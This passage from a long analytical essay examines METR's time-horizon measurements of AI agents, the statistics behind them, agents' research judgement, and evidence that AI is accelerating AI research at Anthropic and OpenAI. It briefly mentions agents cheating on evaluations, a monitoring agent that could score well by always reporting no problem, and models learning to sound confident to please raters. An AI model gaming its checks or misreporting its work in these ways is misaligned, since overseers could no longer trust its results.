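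Random errors in the timings are also large. Alexander Barry of METR compared different people's times on the same task and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. For expert guesses, the range is a factor of four. METR relies on such guesses for most of its longest tasks.

These errors make the best models' horizons too long, because those models pass many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, and METR is more likely to have overestimated those times. Barry estimated the effect by adding extra random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but he warns that the true reduction could be anything from nothing to 60%.

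Barry also treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some models' horizons stayed above eight hours. A few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths therefore can't explain the long horizons.

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, and the confidence intervals became only 14% wider. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

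Measures that compare agents directly with people depend even more on the timings. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures a model by the task length at which it stops being more reliable than METR's human testers. The post's author later calculated that if properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, that length would be only 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The same assumption moved the estimated date at which AI matches people only from early to late 2026.

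### Tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program scores every result, nobody else is involved, and agents rarely have to conserve a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the work, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. Witkin takes this list from METR's paper, but he thinks these differences undermine the chart more than METR admits.

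Kwa and his co-authors scored the longer tasks in METR's original paper on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Agents did much worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result.

That figure is out of date, because it comes from models released by early 2025, when the best time horizon was about 50 minutes. If the messier tasks were also longer, it reflects the effects of both messiness and length. METR found similar but noisier trends in various subsets of its tasks, so its results don't show that progress is confined to the tidiest work. But even its messiest tasks needed answers that a program could score. When METR had people judge agents' work as a whole instead, performance dropped substantially.

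Kwa gives another reason why the tasks may overstate what models can do. Labs can train models on any task that a program can score, and they do so extensively. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the labs use for training, which he says is hard. METR also mostly designs tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, so it may unintentionally choose the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

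Witkin also suspects that models have memorised some answers. He cites METR's statement that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, and estimates that nearly two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original test carried some risk of memorisation. Barry tested this on the larger 2026 set by recalculating the horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards.

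Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, which contributes only five problems. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three problems that Opus 4.5 had failed at least half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at other problems where the aim is to make something run better. The gain is therefore probably real, but a few problems of one type added nearly five hours to the headline figure.

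Time horizons vary widely outside software. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR found similar growth across these domains, but Witkin replied in a comment on Transformer that the other benchmarks share many of the same flaws: annotators guessed how long many of the tasks take, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and labs tune their models for all of them. This objection is a good reason not to count each domain as independent confirmation, but it doesn't show that the growth is false, since a model trained on a kind of task does get better at it.

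### The fitted curve

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026 it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, after finding a mistake in how it had fitted the curve. The model's test results were the same.

METR fits the curve by finding the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Its software had also been applying a penalty that grew with β², a technique called regularisation that statisticians use to discourage extreme values. The penalty pulled β towards zero and made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50% at too long a task length. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

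Even with the corrected method, a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model passes more tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

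| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published figure | about 14.5 hours |
| Fitting mistake corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, counting every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Corrected, adjusted for random error in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected, without public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected, adjusted for random error and without public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

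Barry also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data, some of which assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon. Most gave recent models shorter 50% horizons than METR's method did, though generally within METR's wide confidence intervals.

To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and checked how well they predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best. This suggests that METR's data are too sparse to show reliably how the curve's shape differs between models.

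The 80% horizon is less well supported. Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought", and METR's formula has too few adjustable numbers to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a shorter 80% horizon. Barry found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's figures are about ten times too long. Because these estimates differ so much, a company shouldn't use the published 80% horizon to decide how long a task it can safely delegate.

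*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, criticised METR for having only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that mattered most at the time. A reply pointed out that many different curves produce the same exponential trend, so the growth in horizons doesn't depend on the logistic formula.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a public collection of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude. The study concludes that a horizon summarizes results on one benchmark rather than being a universal constant of the model.

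### A flexible curve for difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, which can bend wherever the data require it. They allowed it to take any shape as long as difficulty never fell as human time rose. All 26 models shared the same curve, so it describes the tasks and not the peculiarities of one model:

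log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task of human length t, α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line.

The spline was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI model, METR's 30-minute tasks are on average barely harder than its two-minute ones. One possible reason is that people spent time reading instructions, which makes a short task take longer for a person without making it much harder for an agent.

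Because of this flat stretch, raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the horizon to move from one task length to another, the model's ability has to increase by β times the difference in their difficulty. That difference is small between three and 30 minutes, so a slightly better model can pass nearly the whole range at once. Tasks keep getting harder between 30 minutes and five hours, so the model has to improve much more.

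Nguyen and Fithian also built a second version that gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. In 83% of the sets of runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent, as the simpler model assumes. Running an agent on the same task many times therefore provides less new information than the same number of independent runs would.

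They tested both versions by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. The baseline was the logistic curve with one common steepness, which did best in Barry's comparison. Both versions beat it on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the new and old curves are nearly the same, so the reanalysis changes the earlier horizons on the chart more than the latest ones.

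Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of the models' abilities, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are slightly wrong.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so it makes no sense to say that capability itself is "improving exponentially". The flat stretch illustrates this well. We can still meaningfully say that the length of task agents can complete has doubled, but each doubling may not be an equal gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or a steep one, and METR's newest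 tasks are longer than any they analysed.

### The level, the growth rate and other work

A measured time horizon is only a rough estimate. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally either. If the factor of 2.3 also applied to the 40 hours or so reported in November 2026, the best agents' horizon could be anything from about two working days to more than two weeks. An error of that size matters less for dates, because horizons double so quickly. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, it would change the date agents reached a given level by about five months.

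The growth rate is much more secure, because an error of the same proportion on every task doesn't affect it. If all of METR's task times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors probably vary between tasks. People with the right expertise might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, so METR could be exaggerating the difference in length between them.

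The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the recorded time T is related to the true time τ by

T = c · τᵏ

The constant c has no effect on the doubling time, but k multiplies it. Kwa says that METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. If those lengths were right for the shortest tasks but ten times too long for the longest, the true span would be a factor of 1,000 and k would be 4/3. A doubling time of seven months would then become a little over nine months. Growth over the whole period since 2019 would still be very rapid, even with such a serious error.

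The recent speed-up is less certain because it depends on a narrower range of tasks. If METR's task lengths were correct at one hour but increasingly overestimated above that, reaching four times the true length at 30 hours, the true doubling time across that range would be about 1.7 times the measured one. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that errors in the longest tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

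ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then be underestimating the growth, the opposite of Witkin's concern. The public data can't rule this out, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test it.

The horizon is least meaningful outside the tasks METR tested. Naam extrapolates from other benchmarks to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading models on 1 September 2026. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies measured horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on their internal work. Critics have objected that the benchmark index may be a poor basis for the extrapolation and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a company can't use METR's chart alone to work out how much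 staff time an agent will save.

Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over to agents. Kwa expects an agent that needs help half as often to fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. He says researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the remaining work themselves to find out how much time agents save.

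## Do results on checkable tasks carry over to judgement?

A program scores every task behind METR's original chart, but it can't judge whether a research question deserves a year of work. Researchers call the ability to pick good questions "research taste". An agent without it could run experiments nonstop and learn little. Agents are clearly worse at judgement than at coding, but their judgement has improved within the past year, and researchers disagree about what that improvement means.

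### Why training favours a quick score

Labs build much of an agent's skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In one common version, the size of the push for attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average score of all attempts at that task. If four of 16 attempts at a coding problem pass, the average is 0.25. Each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, so training makes the model more likely to do what the four successful attempts did.

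Training on scores works well when the scores are right and arrive within minutes. Suppose a scorer gets 30% of attempts wrong at random. Good attempts then pass 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so the gap between them shrinks from 100 percentage points to 40, and training needs about six times as many attempts to pick up the same signal. Consistent errors are worse because more attempts don't average them out. For example, if raters consistently favor confident research proposals, the model learns to sound confident.

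Research directions are hard to score in all these ways. Results may take months or years, a good idea can fail through poor execution, and nobody finds out what the abandoned directions would have produced. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, describes an argument researchers often make that scores from language models, human preferences or simulated research worlds won't be enough to train taste, because even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter.

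That argument seems too strong, because it would also rule out taste in people. A scientist finishes only a few dozen projects in a career, so human taste must come largely from faster feedback, such as small experiments, colleagues' criticism and the record of what worked before. A model could learn from some of the same sources. For example, a lab could show a model two experiments it has already run, ask which one worked better, and score the answer immediately. It is an open question whether many small judgements add up to choosing a good direction for a year.

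Measured progress loosely fits the training explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which labs have targeted. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, though it had little data from before the speed-up. WeirdML is also checkable, since a program scores it, so what labs choose to train on may matter as much as whether a task is checkable.

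*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for the same unevenness within METR's task set and found no clear sign of it. Of the factors tested, only whether a task could be solved with known approaches had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant and appeared on only one measure. The post's author still believes that models are unusually strong at certain kinds of work, and suspects that the pattern is clearer outside METR's set. That is plausible, since a set of only checkable tasks can't reveal much about tasks that are hard to check.

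### METR's judgement tasks

The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 covers both checkable tasks and tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two judgement tasks that are relevant to automating AI research.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, scored them. This is a good test of taste because a designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how an agent might cheat. The researchers considered none of the designs useful.

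The same account also reports a more favourable result, in which METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is compatible with the earlier result if the bar is lower than usefulness, because a design could then be good enough to take seriously but not good enough for METR to use. Both results place the best models close to the threshold.

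Expert ratings like these can be biased. METR's staff may prefer designs that resemble their own, and they may judge a design more harshly if they know a model wrote it. Mixing in human designs without saying who wrote each one would guard against the second bias. It would also show how often METR's own first drafts meet the same standard, which would make "not one" easier to interpret.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments, which requires recognising good reasoning but not producing it. They did worse than people. This skill matters for automated research because agents can generate ideas far faster than anyone can test them, so a lab needs some way to discard the bad ones. But philosophical arguments have no agreed correct scores. If models are graded against people's opinions, a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with them, even when it has the better argument.

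METR had already seen weak judgement in June, when it observed Claude Mythos 5 making poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, despite the model's strong results on hard software tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used an open-ended research task called Sunlight, in which the agent also writes a report, and a benchmark of conceptual argument called LMCA. It used them only to complement its main evidence, which included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks.

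Even in software, automatic tests miss part of the work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their code as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR thinks it unlikely that this was because the agents lacked background the projects' developers had shared in private, since developers on those open-source projects discuss everything in public and METR's staff had read every task to check.

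Sayash Kapoor, the sceptic whose team's agents had their papers rejected, called METR's move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, two days before METR's update, measures how well agents do real research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. These tasks are messier than METR's original ones, and agents do worse on them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention.

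| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula turns these shares into a rough time horizon. If we use the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The October curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's comparison implies.

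Agents at OpenAI had a time horizon of a little over two hours on real research work around the time the press was reporting roughly 40 hours for METR-style tasks. On METR's chart, o3 had reached two hours in April 2025, so the horizon on real research work was about a year and a half behind. The growth rates differ less, with the horizon doubling about every five months on OpenAI's tasks and every 3.6 months in the latest reported trend.

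Each curve has only two points, so its estimates are imprecise, and the tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. If agents succeeded on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout, the share of easy tasks would have to grow from 26% to 72% to explain the whole rise. A smaller shift could still explain part of it. Researchers may instead have come to trust the agents with harder work, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

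The results also depend heavily on who or what decided that a task had succeeded. The Rundown AI doesn't explain this in its account of the November study, beyond calling the figures estimates. In OpenAI's September study, according to The Rundown AI, the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. If the November study did the same and a fifth of outcomes were uncertain, the true figure for two-to-four-hour tasks could be from 37% to 57%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common where quality is a matter of judgement, so leaving them out would hide the cases that matter here.

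Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that serves models to users.

Agents mostly failed at inference code, even though engineers can test it quickly by checking whether the model still gives the right outputs and how fast. They did well at monitoring training runs, which requires judging whether an odd reading matters. These results don't fit a simple divide between checkable work and judgement. Monitoring may look easier than it is, though, because if most runs are healthy, an agent that always reports no problem will usually be right.

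In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage over the agents in coming up with ideas would last. These are impressions from people who work with the agents all day, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the experiment that suggested it.

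### Taste as a bottleneck

Weak judgement wastes more computing power as agents do more work. OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, and more than two thirds of them had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. If one in five of an expert's experiments produces a useful result but only one in 20 of an agent's does, the agent needs four times as much computing power for each useful result. Faster coding can't make up for that, because labs are short of computing power.

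Researchers evidently value the agents anyway. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. That would still leave 60% of the team, so we can't tell from this whether they could do without anyone who chooses what to work on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws the opposite lesson from METR's assessment of Anthropic. He reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. If taste were about to become the limit, he might expect some sign of it by now. But people at Anthropic still supply much of the direction, so the lack of a bottleneck suggests that they can keep up with their agents for now. It is much weaker evidence that the agents could choose directions without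 them. The faster progress METR measured was also on clearly defined tasks.

### Late, or out of reach

One reading of these results is that agents' judgement lags behind their coding but is improving along the same trajectory. Their evaluation design went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, and their success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Any long task, even a checkable one, involves choosing what to try next, so training on longer tasks should build some judgement as a side effect. On this view, agents will have decent research taste a year or two after they master the equivalent coding.

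The other interpretation is that taste is a different skill, which current training mostly doesn't teach. Models would then get better at the parts of research that resemble coding and stay poor at the rest. Naam's figures give this some support. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But those extrapolations are doubtful, and slow growth in reliability isn't the same as a lack of taste.

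The evidence so far slightly favours the first reading, because a skill that training didn't reach at all should not have improved within a year. But the evidence is thin. METR's ratings compare two points in time in words rather than numbers, and OpenAI's tasks mix judgement with plenty of ordinary engineering. Neither can show whether progress will continue past "borderline".

Evidence from the next year should help decide between the two readings. At the latest reported rate, horizons on checkable tasks will grow about tenfold by November 2027. If METR's staff are using evaluations designed by agents by then, the first reading will be much more plausible, especially if labs haven't trained models to design evaluations. It would favour the second reading if the designs are still borderline, or if models improve only at the judgements that labs have found a way to score.

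In a more direct test, agents and experienced researchers would each propose research directions, and the same teams would pursue all of them with the same computing budget, without knowing who had proposed which. Any difference in results would then be due almost entirely to the choice of direction. Such a trial would be expensive. If 30% of the researchers' proposals and 20% of the agents' succeeded, a lab would need about 290 proposals from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

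## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Agents could speed up research without good judgement, as long as people choose the directions and the agents do the work faster than people would. But it is surprisingly hard to measure whether agents save time, even in ordinary programming.

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from large projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, then compared the times. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

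The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had time horizons of about an hour or less, and they knew their own code far better than the models did. In a second round that began in August 2025, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took 4% less time. Both results were also consistent with AI making no difference, but METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models do speed developers up.

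METR could no longer measure how much AI sped up developers' work, because developers had come to depend on the tools. Some refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the rest, the study finds no effect, although AI would have cut the total time by a quarter. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

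### Code counts and staff estimates

Without a trial, most public evidence comes from the labs' own figures. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February.

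Neither figure measures speed. If the 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, or larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

The amount of code is no better as a direct measure. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this was almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how large the real gain could be. In his simplest model, research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning and talking to colleagues:

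output = code^½ × other work^½

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

That model assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can stand in for other work. Kwa therefore also used a more general model, in which researchers move their time to wherever it is most productive. If coding took half their time before AI, then

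U = (½·s^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = s^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is the researcher's uplift, s is how many times faster AI makes coding, and M is the increase in code. The elasticity σ is low if code is a poor substitute for the other work. In the table, M is eight.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 270 times | 1.5% | 2.5 times |
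| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would produce eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. The top row uses the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found in their study of software releases, and it implies that AI makes coding 270 times faster. That is implausible, so either research is less constrained by human effort than software releases are, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old code.

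Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI has made code wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase in output per person is really 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa answers that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in mid-2026, a period when AI was already writing most of the code, so wordiness can't explain most of that rise. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

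The method works well only near an eightfold increase in code per engineer, and code counts become less informative about uplift as agents write more code. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported more than 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. For a 45-fold increase, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12 if σ is 2.

Staff estimates can also be unreliable, as the 2025 trial showed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic. Taken literally, the claim means that AI tools help the company as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. An employee who says "four times" may be thinking only of the tasks they now give to Claude.

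### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff then tried to measure the speed of AI progress itself, using Anthropic's internal data. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models for free.

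METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely, and the company denied some requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

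Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other labs go faster. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where a redaction mattered.

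METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could include unreleased models. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The score also depends on assumptions about how hard the tasks in each benchmark are. Changing these assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

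When METR pooled the data with models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap, and the published data aren't enough to tell which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and make 1.4 the better figure. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are, in which case the pooled figure compares Anthropic with rivals whose scores overstate their models' abilities.

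A one-time jump in scores can also look like faster growth. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models make that much less likely. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted well.

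| Analysis of Anthropic's progress | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 to 3 plausible |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| AECI, other assumptions about the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, all developers' models pooled | 1.4 times |
| AECI, with a one-time jump at Mythos (dprkay) | 1.63 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though not everyone on the team agreed. The judgement rests partly on the redacted evidence, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR. Its record is a reason to trust it, and so is its public criticism of the redactions, which it made knowing that it might lose access later. But a sceptic who looks only at the published numbers can reasonably believe that the speed-up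 was much smaller.

Whatever caused the speed-up in scores, it has continued since METR's visit. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Lifland (2026) noticed that Anthropic's December figures include an unreleased model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A commenter on the same thread put the gain between the company's best internal models of September and November at 4.5 points. That is 27 points a year, close to the 29 in METR's faster trend.

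### How much of it is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train each model. This fits McCandlish's later statement, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and often far less.

METR had no decisive evidence on what caused the change, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

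Speedups from different causes multiply, so the natural way to apply the 80% attributed to AI is on a logarithmic scale. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and other causes account for 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Across METR's plausible range, AI's factor would be about 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 2.4 if it is three times as fast. All of these figures assume that the 80% is right, and METR calls it a guess.

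If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, it must be speeding up individual researchers by considerably more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour it would take to double the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, and the training runs aren't growing faster than before, so software has to improve two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that the increase needed today is perhaps ten times.

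Cotra notes that this matches what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji votes to estimate that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR gave these polls little weight, and the agreement is weak evidence because both numbers are so rough.

Kwa's estimate for the second quarter fits much worse. By Cotra's rule, an uplift of 2.5 would make software improve only about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by less than that. Both estimates could be right, because Kwa counted only the help from coding agents and models improved between June and October. If both are right, though, much of the faster progress in the first half of 2026 must have come from something else, which would be a reason to doubt that AI now explains as much as 80%.

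AI can speed up research without doing it alone. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Several forecasters still shortened their timelines after the assessment.

### Anthropic's threshold and METR's reviews

Anthropic has a formal reason to care whether the factor is two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, a model crosses it on two conditions:

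- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
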